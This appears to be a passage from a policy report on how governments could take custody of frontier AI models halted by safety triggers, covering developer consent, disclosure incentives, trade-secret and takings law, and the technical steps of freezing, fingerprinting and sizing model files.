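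It would be safer for each custodian to hold only the models that its own country's developers had halted, with inspectors from the rival country watching. No dangerous model would then have to pass from one rival to the other. Each government would also have a reason to tolerate the other's inspectors, since expelling them would probably get its own inspectors expelled from the other site. This is the arrangement the United States and China could most plausibly accept, although it would not protect either from a host willing to lose access to the other's site. Developers in other countries would need a third site, which would be better placed in a neutral country than in either rival.

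## Whether the developer consents

Most of the legal obstacles to custody disappear if the developer agrees to the transfer. A company can give a public body a copy of its model, lend engineers to that body and promise to lock its other copies, usually without a new statute. No developer appears to have agreed to this for a halted model, but American developers have accepted a good deal of government testing, and some accepted more under pressure in 2026.

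### Before training, after the trigger, or under threat

Before a training run starts, a developer can promise to hand over the model if the run meets a trigger. Nobody knows then whether the run will meet it, so the developer accepts only a risk of losing the model, which its investors can take into account. Its competitors can sign the same terms.

A government could make the promise a condition of a licence to train, but in the United States that would almost certainly need a new law. A contract is easier. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) suggests that the President could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers that would protect them from antitrust claims, and that federal agencies could then favour companies that comply. Thomas wants to use the agreement to set up an industry standards body, but it could also contain a custody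 clause.

If the parties wait until after the trigger to negotiate, they can fit the terms to what the model did. But the bargaining is harder, because the developer now knows what it stands to lose. A developer that is frightened of its model may be glad to share responsibility for it, while one that suspects a false alarm will hold out for better terms. There may also be little time. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first warning about the model, and lawyers could easily spend that long on a contract.

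Consent under threat is the least secure of the three. In American contract law, an agreement is generally voidable if one side made an improper threat that left the other no reasonable alternative. A good-faith warning that the government will use a power it has is usually not improper. The agreement's validity therefore depends largely on whether the government has the power it threatens to use, and it is doubtful that the US government has the power to take exclusive custody. An unwilling developer can also comply only with the letter of the agreement, delivering the files but withholding the help needed to use them.

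### Terms to settle

The agreement has to define its scope. Researchers who want to know when a dangerous behaviour first appeared need earlier checkpoints as well as the final weights, and probably the training data and logs. The developer will want to hand over as few of these extra files as possible, because they reveal how it trains its models. The agreement should also cover what the custodian may do with the model and whether the developer may keep using its own copy. These terms are easier to specify after a trigger than before training, when nobody knows what there will be to investigate.

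Staff support is easy to promise vaguely, so a useful clause would specify how many engineers the developer lends, for how long and at whose expense. It would also let them answer the custodian's questions without clearing each answer with the company. Anthropic's promise of a dedicated research team when the June export controls ended is a loose precedent.

If the model escapes from the custodian's site, people it harms may sue both the developer and the custodian. The developer will want the government to cover its losses, but US agencies generally cannot offer an unlimited indemnity unless Congress has authorised one, because the Antideficiency Act stops them from committing money that Congress has not provided. The agreement would need to cap the indemnity or rely on a statute that authorises an unlimited one. The developer will also worry that plaintiffs could treat the handover as an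 admission that it built something dangerous.

The developer has reason to suppress findings that would damage its reputation, and the government has reason to suppress findings that would reveal methods of attack. A reasonable compromise would give the developer a fixed period to ask for the removal of trade secrets, but no veto over the conclusions.

Finally, the agreement must say when the custodian returns or deletes the model, when the developer may resume training, and who makes those decisions.

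### What developers have accepted so far

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, test their models. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models in classified environments before release, according to Machine Herald's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* (2026). US developers also work with the UK's AISI. These arrangements let the institutes study a model, and perhaps hold a temporary copy, but do not commit a company to hand over a model if it fails a test.

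President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, offered developers a further voluntary arrangement. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, a developer may ask the government whether a model in development counts as a "covered frontier model", give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, and EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that industry representatives had objected that the longer period would delay their products. A custodian that asked for a year with a halted model would face the same objection much more strongly.

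The order's protections for developers resemble custody terms. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, they cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, nondisclosure and use. The protection covering use could become a limit on the purposes the model may be used for. However, the government uses a classified benchmark to decide which models are covered, and WSGR Data Advisor's lawyers think a developer would have little ability to challenge the result.

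The order expressly disclaims compulsory licensing, but within weeks critics were arguing that the government had introduced it anyway. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's models. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news". A wider launch had to wait for the administration's approval, which Axios reported on July 8. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI must have noticed what had just happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion on the day of the limited release. OpenAI's reasons for agreeing are hard to prove, but the threat was recent and the company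 had planned a different launch.

In July the White House went further and began deciding who got early access to some powerful models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relays a CNBC report that the government had to approve the partner lists for two early-access programmes, Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. The companies had previously chosen the partners themselves. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. As with the June directive, the government gained control without holding the model files.

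Officials presented the finished framework to companies at the White House on August 4. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the firms that attended agreed to it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) adds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The public has not seen the text, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes parts of it. The framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the models must stay in high-security environments, with limits on which employees can access them and detailed logs of everyone who does.

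This is the nearest thing to a deposited copy that American developers have accepted. The reported terms suggest that the government may hold the files for a month, although the terms would also be met if the files stayed in a secure room at the developer. But officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, and a model halted during training may never reach that stage.

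Secrecy is a further problem with basing custody on this framework. Smaller developers don't know what they would be agreeing to, and outsiders can't check whether the government keeps its commitments. In October, Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that it was still unclear whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a company that has joined might be unable to deposit a halted model with an international body.

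### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would concede

All three companies published plans for federal regulation in June. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would eventually require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block the release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain its response. OpenAI also wants CAISI to have access to classified computers that can run frontier models, which implies that the government would have a working copy, at least temporarily.

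Khan (2026), in a commentary also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, objects that the deadline makes the requirement only as strong as CAISI's staffing. An underfunded evaluator would run out of time, and the models would be released anyway. The same clause would be worse in a custody agreement, because a developer could recover a dangerous model by waiting for an overworked laboratory to miss the deadline.

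Anthropic conceded more eight days later. Khan describes its plan as a testing regime modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block a deployment that failed testing or reverse one that had already happened. Anthropic's later draft bill would require the government to win in court before using this power to stop a model's use.

Google proposed an industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under a government agency's supervision. Thomas explains that membership of such a body is compulsory, the industry funds it, and the supervising agency can direct or veto its actions. Google would therefore accept binding rules that the companies help write. A developer would almost certainly dispute a custody order, but Thomas finds that proposals of this kind contain little about enforcement,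 including what happens when a developer disputes a finding.

Google also wants each country to test its own companies' models and recognise other countries' approvals. This would suit the arrangement in which rival states each hold only the models their own developers halted.

OpenAI's plan does not require a developer to surrender a model after a halt, and neither Khan nor Thomas reports such a requirement in the other two plans. The plans deal mainly with what must happen before a company releases a model. OpenAI's comes closest to covering unreleased models, because outside assessors would periodically examine powerful models that a company uses internally and its progress in automating AI research. Those assessors might discover that a model had met a trigger, but they would have no right to take it away.

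### How Anthropic refused the Pentagon

A dispute in early 2026 gives some idea of the consequences a developer can face for refusing. It was about the terms on which the US military used Claude, Anthropic's main model, and nobody asked for custody. Most of the facts come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

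In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its usage restrictions and make Claude available to the military "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, because it did not think Claude was safe for either. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, Hegseth would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its partners and other federal agencies. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. A court later observed that these threats contradicted each other, since the second treated the company as essential to national security.

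Anthropic publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, shortly before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then carried out the first threat, so no court has decided whether the Defense Production Act could have forced the company to comply.

The government relied on two procurement laws, and Anthropic challenged its use of each in a separate court, with opposite results. In California, Judge Lin ruled in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism, denied it a fair process and exceeded its authority under one of the laws. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under the other law, so the Pentagon could continue removing Claude from its systems. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says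 US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the majority thought the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing national security work.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on November 20, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it, because the full court had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

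A developer can refuse, but refusing can be expensive. Anthropic had an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records Anthropic's evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. The government has less of this leverage over a company that doesn't sell to it. When the appeals court declined to suspend the exclusion in April, it described the potential loss as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". During a war, a judge might weigh a developer's objection to custody the same way.

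The dispute also shows how weak a purpose limit can be once someone else is running the model. Anthropic's bans were purely contractual, and the company could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. A developer that deposited a halted model with a public laboratory would be in the same position unless the agreement gave an outside inspector access or required the limits to be built into the computers. Because the Pentagon tried to remove restrictions it had earlier accepted, developers have good reason to insist on such safeguards before they consent.

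### When it pays to report a trigger

All three forms of consent depend on somebody knowing that the trigger has fired. Often only the developer will know, and it may prefer to say nothing. A simple model shows how large the penalty for silence must be to make disclosure the better choice for the developer.

Let V be the model's value to the developer, and c the share of that value the government pays when it takes the model. Let q be the chance that someone discovers a concealed trigger, and F the penalty for concealment. A developer that reports the trigger loses the model and receives cV. One that conceals it keeps the full V with probability 1 − q. With probability q it is caught, in which case it loses the model, still receives cV and pays F. On average, concealment is therefore worth (1 − q)V + q(cV − F). Reporting is at least as good when

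F ≥ (1 − c)V(1 − q)/q

Suppose the model is worth $10 billion to the developer and the chance of discovery is 0.5. If the government pays half that amount, the penalty must be at least $5 billion. If it pays 90%, $1 billion is enough. The table gives the minimum penalty for other illustrative values, with V still at $10 billion.

| Chance of discovery (q) | No compensation | Half compensated (c = 0.5) | 90% compensated (c = 0.9) |
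|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $90 billion | $45 billion | $9 billion |
| 0.25 | $30 billion | $15 billion | $3 billion |
| 0.5 | $10 billion | $5 billion | $1 billion |
| 0.9 | $1.1 billion | $0.56 billion | $0.11 billion |

Penalties in current proposals are small by comparison. The FRONTIER Act's maximum of $10 million a day would take 500 days to reach $5 billion. The EU's limit of 3% of annual turnover would reach that amount only for a company with turnover of about $167 billion or more. Much larger fines would not help if the developer could not pay them.

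Generous compensation reduces the penalty needed, but it costs the public money every time a developer is honest. In the example, raising c from 0.5 to 0.9 would add $4 billion to the cost of each transfer, whereas a penalty that deters everyone costs nothing to collect. If compensation exceeded the model's real value, a company with a disappointing model could profit by deliberately setting off a trigger. The effect of compensation on developers therefore depends heavily on how the government measures the loss.

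The formula assumes that the government still pays compensation after it catches a developer hiding a trigger. If concealment forfeits the payment, the required penalty falls to V(1 − q − c)/q, or to zero if that is negative. With q and c both at 0.5, no fine is needed, since the developer would choose between a certain $5 billion and an even chance of $10 billion or nothing. This is a good reason to get consent before training, when the contract can make payment conditional on prompt reporting. After a forced transfer, the constitutional duty to pay for a taking could make forfeiture harder to defend.

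The calculation also assumes that the developer cares only about average financial returns, that it earns nothing from a concealed model before being caught, and that custody removes all the model's value. Prison sentences for executives, damage to the company's reputation and fear of what the model might do would all make the developer more likely to report, while months of secret profit would make it less likely to. A developer that deposits a copy keeps much of the model's value, as long as it can eventually resume work. If a deposit cost it only 5% of V and the government paid nothing, the minimum penalty at q = 0.5 would be $500 million, a tenth of the figure for exclusive custody at half compensation. Developers are therefore much more likely to report triggers honestly if the usual consequence is a deposit.

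Mandatory outside testing raises q. Suppose there is a 25% chance that an employee or a leak exposes the trigger, and a 60% chance that an independent test detects it. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one reveals the trigger is 1 − (0.75 × 0.4), or 70%. With half compensation, the minimum penalty falls from $15 billion to about $2.1 billion. Testing also addresses a case the formula leaves out, in which a developer avoids learning about a trigger by not looking for one. Without outside testing, heavy penalties for concealment would make that more tempting.

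The timing of the test matters as much as its accuracy. A test before public release does not change q if the developer plans to use the model only to speed up its own research. The August framework has this weakness if companies follow the advice to submit models that are nearly ready for release. Thomas would require models to pass safety tests even if only the developer's own staff will use them, which would catch more hidden triggers. Testers would need access to checkpoints during the run to catch a trigger that fires in training.

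## Trade secrets and compensation

A developer that hands over a halted model exposes valuable secrets to people it doesn't employ. Several laws forbid those people to reveal what they learn, but most of these laws do more to punish leakers than to compensate the developer. In the United States, compensation for the transfer itself depends on whether the transfer is a taking, which means government appropriation of private property. The amount could range from almost nothing to more than the model cost to train.

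### What a transfer exposes

Information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable precautions to keep it secret and it has economic value because it is not generally known. According to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), companies often claim this protection for material that may not qualify, because nobody can check the claim without seeing the material. A custodian would see the material and could reject exaggerated claims.

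Model weights almost certainly qualify as trade secrets. Developers guard them closely, and *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on preventing their theft, notes that for many companies the trained model is the entire product. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that a model's activations, the intermediate values it computes as it runs, may also help someone reconstruct it. The custodian's experiment logs could therefore need the same protection as the weights.

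The architecture (the arrangement of the model's layers and connections) and the training code qualify as trade secrets while they remain unpublished, but trade secret law does not stop a rival from working out the same design independently. The custodian needs the architecture to run the model, but it needs the training code only to train the model further or reproduce the training run that met the trigger.

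A data recipe is a developer's choice of training data, including the proportions and order in which it is used. Courts are still deciding how much of this a state can require developers to publish. Since January 2026, California has required them to publish a summary of the datasets they train on. xAI, the developer of Grok, sued to block the law. According to LawAI, xAI argues that publication would destroy the value of its trade secrets and so take its property. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published their summaries.

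On March 5 a federal judge refused to suspend the law. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that the judge found only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, and did not rule that the law was constitutional. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that an appeals court heard the case on November 18 and had not published a decision ten days later. A detailed recipe has a much stronger claim to secrecy than the high-level summary California requires. Privacy law, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, may also bar a developer from sharing some of the data itself, even privately.

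OpenAI published its main findings from safety tests on Astra, so those are no longer secret. Unpublished results may qualify as trade secrets if they would save a rival the cost of running the same tests, but a result isn't commercially valuable just because it is embarrassing. Findings that the custodian produces do not automatically belong to the developer, although they may reveal the developer's methods.

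A developer can give a trade secret to a custodian without losing legal protection for it, provided the custodian has a duty to keep it confidential. The US Supreme Court confirmed in *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984) that a company loses its property right in a secret if it reveals the secret to people with no such duty. The developer should therefore get a confidentiality agreement before transferring any files. EACCNY, a transatlantic business association, notes that courts want to know precisely what is secret and why its secrecy has value, so the agreement should list each secret item.

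### Public leaks and quiet ones

If the weights leak to the public, a competitor could offer the model to customers at negligible marginal cost. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that thieves could also remove the safeguards and redistribute the model at scale. Once enough people have the files, the developer loses its trade secret, and no court order can restore it.

A rival can also learn trade secrets from a custodian without obtaining any files. A scientist who has studied the model for six months may remember how the developer mixed its data or why it abandoned a design, and then take a job with a competitor. Officials of a member government may tell companies at home what their inspectors report. MIRI's draft treaty could make this easier, because it would give the US and China unfiltered information relevant to compliance.

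Someone who can only query the model might still copy some of its abilities through distillation. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* cites reports that ChatGPT-5 cost more than $2 billion to develop, while DeepSeek's R1 needed about $6 million of marginal training compute. OpenAI alleges that DeepSeek built R1 partly by distilling ChatGPT's answers. The two figures measure different things, but the gap is large enough to give rivals a reason to try distillation.

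Covert leaks of trade secrets are very hard to prove. In June 2026, a federal judge dismissed xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of obtaining its secrets through former xAI employees. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* explains that it may be impossible to tell whether stolen code contributed to a rival's model without deep access to that rival's weights, data and development history. A developer whose methods leaked through a custodian would have the same difficulty, and might not know which visitor to suspect.

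It is therefore better to limit what each person sees. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) discusses phased disclosure, in which officials get more information only if earlier disclosures suggest a problem. Researchers at a custodian could start with the weights and architecture, and ask for the data recipe only if their results pointed to the training data.

The European Commission has strict rules for a related situation. When a company facing a fine under the AI Act wants unredacted documents from the Commission's file, only named outside lawyers and experts may read them, and they may not tell the company what the documents contain. Any of them who joins that company or a competitor within three years of the investigation must inform the Commission. A custodian could go further and temporarily bar visiting scientists from taking such jobs.

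### Who has to keep the secrets

The US Code's *Trade Secrets Act* makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal trade secrets they learn at work, unless the law authorises the disclosure. Offenders face a fine, up to a year in prison and dismissal. The Act also covers a few outsiders, such as company employees on formal assignment to an agency, but not ordinary contractors or visiting foreign scientists, whom a custodian would have to bind by contract. Prosecutors must prove that the employee knew the information was confidential, according to the US Department of Justice's *Protection Of Government Property*. A conviction would bring the developer no money, and the Supreme Court held in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) that companies cannot sue under the Act.

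They can, however, ask a court to review an agency's decision to release their information. This matters because anyone may request records from a US agency under the Freedom of Information Act. Exemption 4 of that Act allows the agency to withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and the Trade Secrets Act usually requires it to. A journalist might get a federal custodian's summary of its tests, but almost certainly not the model's weights.

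Article 78 of the EU AI Act allows the Commission, national regulators and anyone else involved in applying the Act to request only data that is strictly necessary for their work. They may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it adequately. This could help an international investigation, but it gives more people access to the trade secrets.

Article 78 contains no penalty or compensation scheme of its own. A developer could sue the EU for damages in the EU's courts, but would have to prove a sufficiently serious breach and a resulting loss. The Commission can dismiss an outside expert whose security is inadequate. It can also disclose a business secret from formal proceedings if there is an overriding interest in doing so, but it must first give the company a week to object.

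The TRIPS agreement, the WTO's treaty on intellectual property, is of limited use to a developer. Article 39.3 covers only test data that companies must submit to governments for marketing approval of new drugs and farm chemicals. Governments must protect this data against "unfair commercial use", a term the treaty does not define (Buick 2019), but they may disclose it where necessary to protect the public. Negotiators rejected a proposal for exclusive rights in the data. A halted model falls outside this clause and has only the treaty's general protection for trade secrets, which concerns dishonest commercial practices. Because TRIPS binds governments, a developer would also have to persuade its own government to bring a complaint.

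The best precedent for an international custodian is the *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* to the Chemical Weapons Convention. The annex sets confidentiality rules for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects chemical plants, many of them privately owned. Inspectors may request only the information they need and must take as little as possible away from the site. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last five years after they leave, which would probably outlast the commercial value of most AI training methods. The OPCW must give a country 30 days' notice before clearing an employee to see confidential information about activities there. Member governments must protect whatever the OPCW sends them, and its director-general must discipline staff who break the rules.

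### When the custodian has immunity

The annex exempts the OPCW itself from liability when its staff breach confidentiality. A special commission considers disputes between the organisation and a member country, but the annex gives companies no claim of their own. The director-general can waive an employee's immunity in serious cases. Without a waiver, a company whose secrets leaked might have nobody at the OPCW to sue.

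Congress dealt with this by making the US government pay. Under the US Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, a company can sue the United States for takings and other wrongs by OPCW inspectors, and the government may not claim immunity. The company must first produce enough evidence that an official or inspector divulged or took its proprietary information without authorisation. The government must then disprove the claim. Among other factors, the court considers whether the technology emerged elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection. This factor would suit AI well, because a rival's sudden progress may be the developer's only evidence.

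A company with a takings claim has to give a year's notice, during which the government seeks redress by diplomatic and other means. If the United States has to pay, it can pursue a country that directed its inspector to take the information and refuses to reimburse the cost. It must also impose at least ten years of sanctions on the inspector. Under a separate section of the US Code, OPCW staff can also face up to five years in prison for unauthorised disclosure, although prosecutors would presumably need a waiver of immunity first.

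A statute on halted models should copy these provisions, even if the custodian is a purely American body. Courts generally find a taking only where the loss results from something the government authorised, so an employee's unauthorised sale of a model to a rival would generally not qualify. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows some negligence claims but excludes those based on policy judgments, which might include decisions about how much to spend on security. Without an express right to payment, a developer could lose the whole value of its model through the government's carelessness and recover nothing.

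### Monsanto's pesticide data

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Monsanto, a chemical company, spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data, which it submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register its pesticides. The law allowed the EPA to use the data when considering rivals' applications and to release some of it to the public. Monsanto argued that both were takings.

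The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property under the Fifth Amendment if state law treats them as property. Their value lies in keeping competitors out, so disclosure can destroy the property even if the owner can still use the information. Whether the EPA had to pay depended on what the law promised when Monsanto submitted the data:

- Before October 22, 1972, pesticide law did not promise to keep such data confidential, so there was no taking.
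- From then until September 30, 1978, companies could designate their trade secrets, and the law guaranteed confidentiality and exclusive use. Breaking that guarantee could be a taking.
- From October 1, 1978, the law told companies how the EPA would use and disclose their data. Monsanto submitted data anyway to obtain registrations, so there was no taking.

A law passed before training begins could work in the same way. If developers knew from the law that a custodian would study any model that met a trigger, they could hardly claim later to have expected exclusive control. Mark and Scher similarly advise regulators to define what "entitlement" a laboratory has to develop a model and when that entitlement begins.

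The Court also did not regard the Trade Secrets Act as a promise of confidentiality, so a developer should insist on an express one. Justice O'Connor disagreed, because she thought the Act's criminal penalties were at least as good a reason to expect secrecy as the 1972 guarantee. She also thought that use within an agency harmed the owner less than public disclosure, which supports treating a custodian's private research more leniently than a leak.

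However, Monsanto received valuable registrations in exchange for its data, while the developer of a halted model would hand it over and still be unable to sell it. The government would have to argue that the benefit was permission to train, which no American developer currently needs. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat farmers' freedom to sell raisins as a government benefit of this kind. It distinguished Monsanto's case partly because raisins "are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack," but a model halted for its hacking skills is more like a dangerous pesticide.

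A developer usually can't stop a taking that the law authorises. It has to hand over the property and then sue for payment in the Court of Federal Claims. If no law authorised the transfer, a court could block it, as the Supreme Court did with the seizure of the steel mills.

### Seizing a model and restricting its use

*Horne* would be the developer's best precedent against exclusive custody without payment. The government had required raisin growers to surrender part of their crop, and the Court held that this physical appropriation was a taking, even though the crop was movable property, not land. Exclusive custody would likewise transfer the property from the developer to the government.

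The government could reply that a model is only information. In Monsanto's case, the US Department of Justice's *Reply Brief for the Appellant* dismissed analogies with physical invasion as "overdrawn". But Monsanto kept its data and could go on using it, whereas exclusive custody would deprive a developer of the model altogether.

An order that only restricts use is much easier to defend. Courts weigh the character of the government's action, its economic impact, and how far it interferes with the owner's reasonable investment expectations. A temporary order to leave a dangerous model switched off would probably not be a taking, even if it was very expensive for the developer. It is less certain whether an order to deposit a copy would be one. The government acquires something, but the developer keeps its own copy and, if the custodian keeps the secret, its advantage over competitors, so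 a court might find a taking but award very little compensation.

The government's best argument against paying for exclusive custody would be that the model is dangerous and that the developer had notice of the custody rule. Owners have no general right to use property in ways that threaten others. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Supreme Court did not require Virginia to pay landowners for the value of cedar trees it had ordered them to cut down because the trees carried a disease harmful to nearby apple orchards. If Congress had announced the custody rule before training began, the developer would also have known the risk of losing custody.

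This defence justifies stopping or even deleting a model better than it justifies keeping one for years of research. It would look weaker still if the research showed that the trigger was a false alarm. Prior notice of the restriction would not necessarily defeat a claim either, because the Court held in *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* (2001) that people who acquire land after a restriction takes effect can still challenge it as a taking. Congress would be wise to provide for payment from the start.

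### What a halted model is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer spent $1 billion training a model that would earn $6 billion in profit if released, before subtracting the training cost. A trigger has halted the model, and there is a 25% chance that regulators will clear it. If they don't, it earns nothing.

| Measure | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement cost | The cost of training the model again | $1 billion |
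| Unrestricted profit | Profit if release were certain | $6 billion |
| Expected profit | 25% of $6 billion | $1.5 billion |

Just compensation is normally the market value at the time of the taking, based on the owner's loss rather than the government's gain. An informed buyer would know about the trigger and would not pay $6 billion for a model that will probably never go on sale. The model lost $4.5 billion of that value because it might be dangerous, and would have lost it even if the developer had kept custody. Expected profit is therefore the best measure of compensation for permanent exclusive custody.

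The $1.5 billion might still need adjusting if the developer is legally allowed to train an equivalent model with the same chance of clearance. The developer could then restore its position for $1 billion plus the cost of the delay, so replacement cost would be the better measure. Such cases will be rare, because the new model would probably trigger the same halt.

Some of the profit may also come from things the developer keeps. JD Supra's *February Trade Secrets Litigation Brief* describes a federal appeals court ruling that trade secret damages must reflect the value of the secret itself, not of the whole business that uses it. The same reasoning applies to a taking, although that is a different kind of claim. If half the $6 billion depended on data centres, staff and customers that the developer could use just as profitably for other products, its expected loss would be $750 million.

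Temporary exclusive custody could cost the developer almost as much as permanent custody, because competitors will keep releasing better models. If the model could earn only $2 billion by the time the custodian returned it, the developer would have lost 25% of $4 billion, or $1 billion.

None of the three amounts fits a deposited copy, since the developer still has the model and can earn the full profit if regulators clear it. Paying replacement cost would give the developer $1 billion for something it had not lost. Following *Monsanto*, the payment should match any fall in the model's market value that the deposit causes, mainly through the added risk of a leak. If the deposit adds a 2% chance of a leak that would wipe out the profit, the expected loss is 2% of $1.5 billion, or $30 million. The government should also pay for the engineers it borrows.

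Instead of paying the $30 million in advance, the government could promise to cover the actual loss if the model leaks. This would give it a financial reason to guard the files. The loss would be about $1.5 billion if the leak happened while the model was halted, and up to $6 billion if it happened just after regulators cleared it.

The hardest number to establish is the 25% chance that regulators will clear the model. The developer would argue that the model was almost certainly safe, and the government would argue that it almost certainly wasn't. For exclusive custody, they could avoid this dispute by agreeing that the government will pay $6 billion if regulators eventually clear the model and nothing if they don't. This also costs $1.5 billion on average, but a developer that expected nothing for a dangerous model would have more reason to hide one. The government would also save $6 billion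 if the model were never cleared, so someone independent of the government would have to make that decision.

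## Handing over, securing and running the model

A transfer has seven steps. The developer freezes the files, lists every copy, records a fingerprint of each, encrypts the files the custodian needs and moves them. The custodian then confirms that the model it received behaves like the original, and the developer deletes or locks any remaining copies. A competent team could probably finish most of this within days. The last step is the weak point because nobody can prove that every other copy is gone.

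### Freezing, listing and fingerprinting

Once the files are frozen, nobody can change, copy or delete them. To freeze them, the developer stops every program that runs the model or writes to its files, and withdraws staff access. It also turns off automatic clean-up, because training software often keeps only the latest few checkpoints and erases the rest, which may include the ones that show when a dangerous behaviour first appeared. The freeze should come within hours of the trigger, because negotiating the transfer could take weeks and any employee with access could copy the weights until the files are frozen.

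The developer then lists every checkpoint and copy, with its location and the people who have had access to it. The list has to include altered versions, such as those compressed to run more cheaply or fine-tuned for particular jobs. The developer should be able to find most copies through storage records and access logs, but some may have left the data centre. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that weights are sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, although developers will probably confine them to data centres in future.

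Next, a program calculates a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, of each file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. Changing a single weight produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. The custodian repeats the calculation when the files arrive and compares the results.

A match shows that the custodian received the file on the list, but a dishonest developer could have listed a weakened version of the model. To prevent this, developers could send an outside body the fingerprint of each checkpoint as soon as they save it. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the weights, so this would expose no trade secrets, and after a trigger the developer could not substitute another model undetected. Fingerprints are much less useful for finding hidden copies, because changing one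 weight produces a model that behaves the same but no longer matches.

### How large the files are

Suppose the halted model has two trillion parameters, or weights, each stored in two bytes. Together they would take up 4 terabytes, which fits on one portable drive.

Resuming training exactly where it stopped takes several times more data. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, keeps two running averages for every weight, based on the recent adjustments to it. Training software usually keeps a more precise copy of the weights as well. Typical sizes would be:

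| Data | Bytes per parameter | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Weights for running the model | 2 | 4 terabytes |
| More precise copy of the weights | 4 | 8 terabytes |
| Two running averages | 8 | 16 terabytes |
| Everything | 14 | 28 terabytes |

For a developer with 40 checkpoints, the weights alone would take up 160 terabytes. With the extra training state, the total would be 1,120 terabytes.

A custodian that only studies the model may not need the optimizer state, which includes averages saved from training. To question the model, test it for dangerous skills or examine its internal calculations, researchers need only the weights, the architecture, and the software that turns text into numbers the model can process. They can also fine-tune it without the saved state, because a new training run builds up its own averages. They need the saved state only to replay part of the original run, for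 example to find out why a behaviour appeared, and then they also need the training data in its original order.

Under exclusive custody, leaving the training state with the developer would be a serious mistake. The state includes a complete and more precise copy of the weights, so a developer that handed over the 4 terabytes of weights but kept the 24 terabytes of training state would still have the model. Leaving the state behind does make the transfer smaller and gives a thief at the custodian's site slightly less to steal.

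### Moving the files

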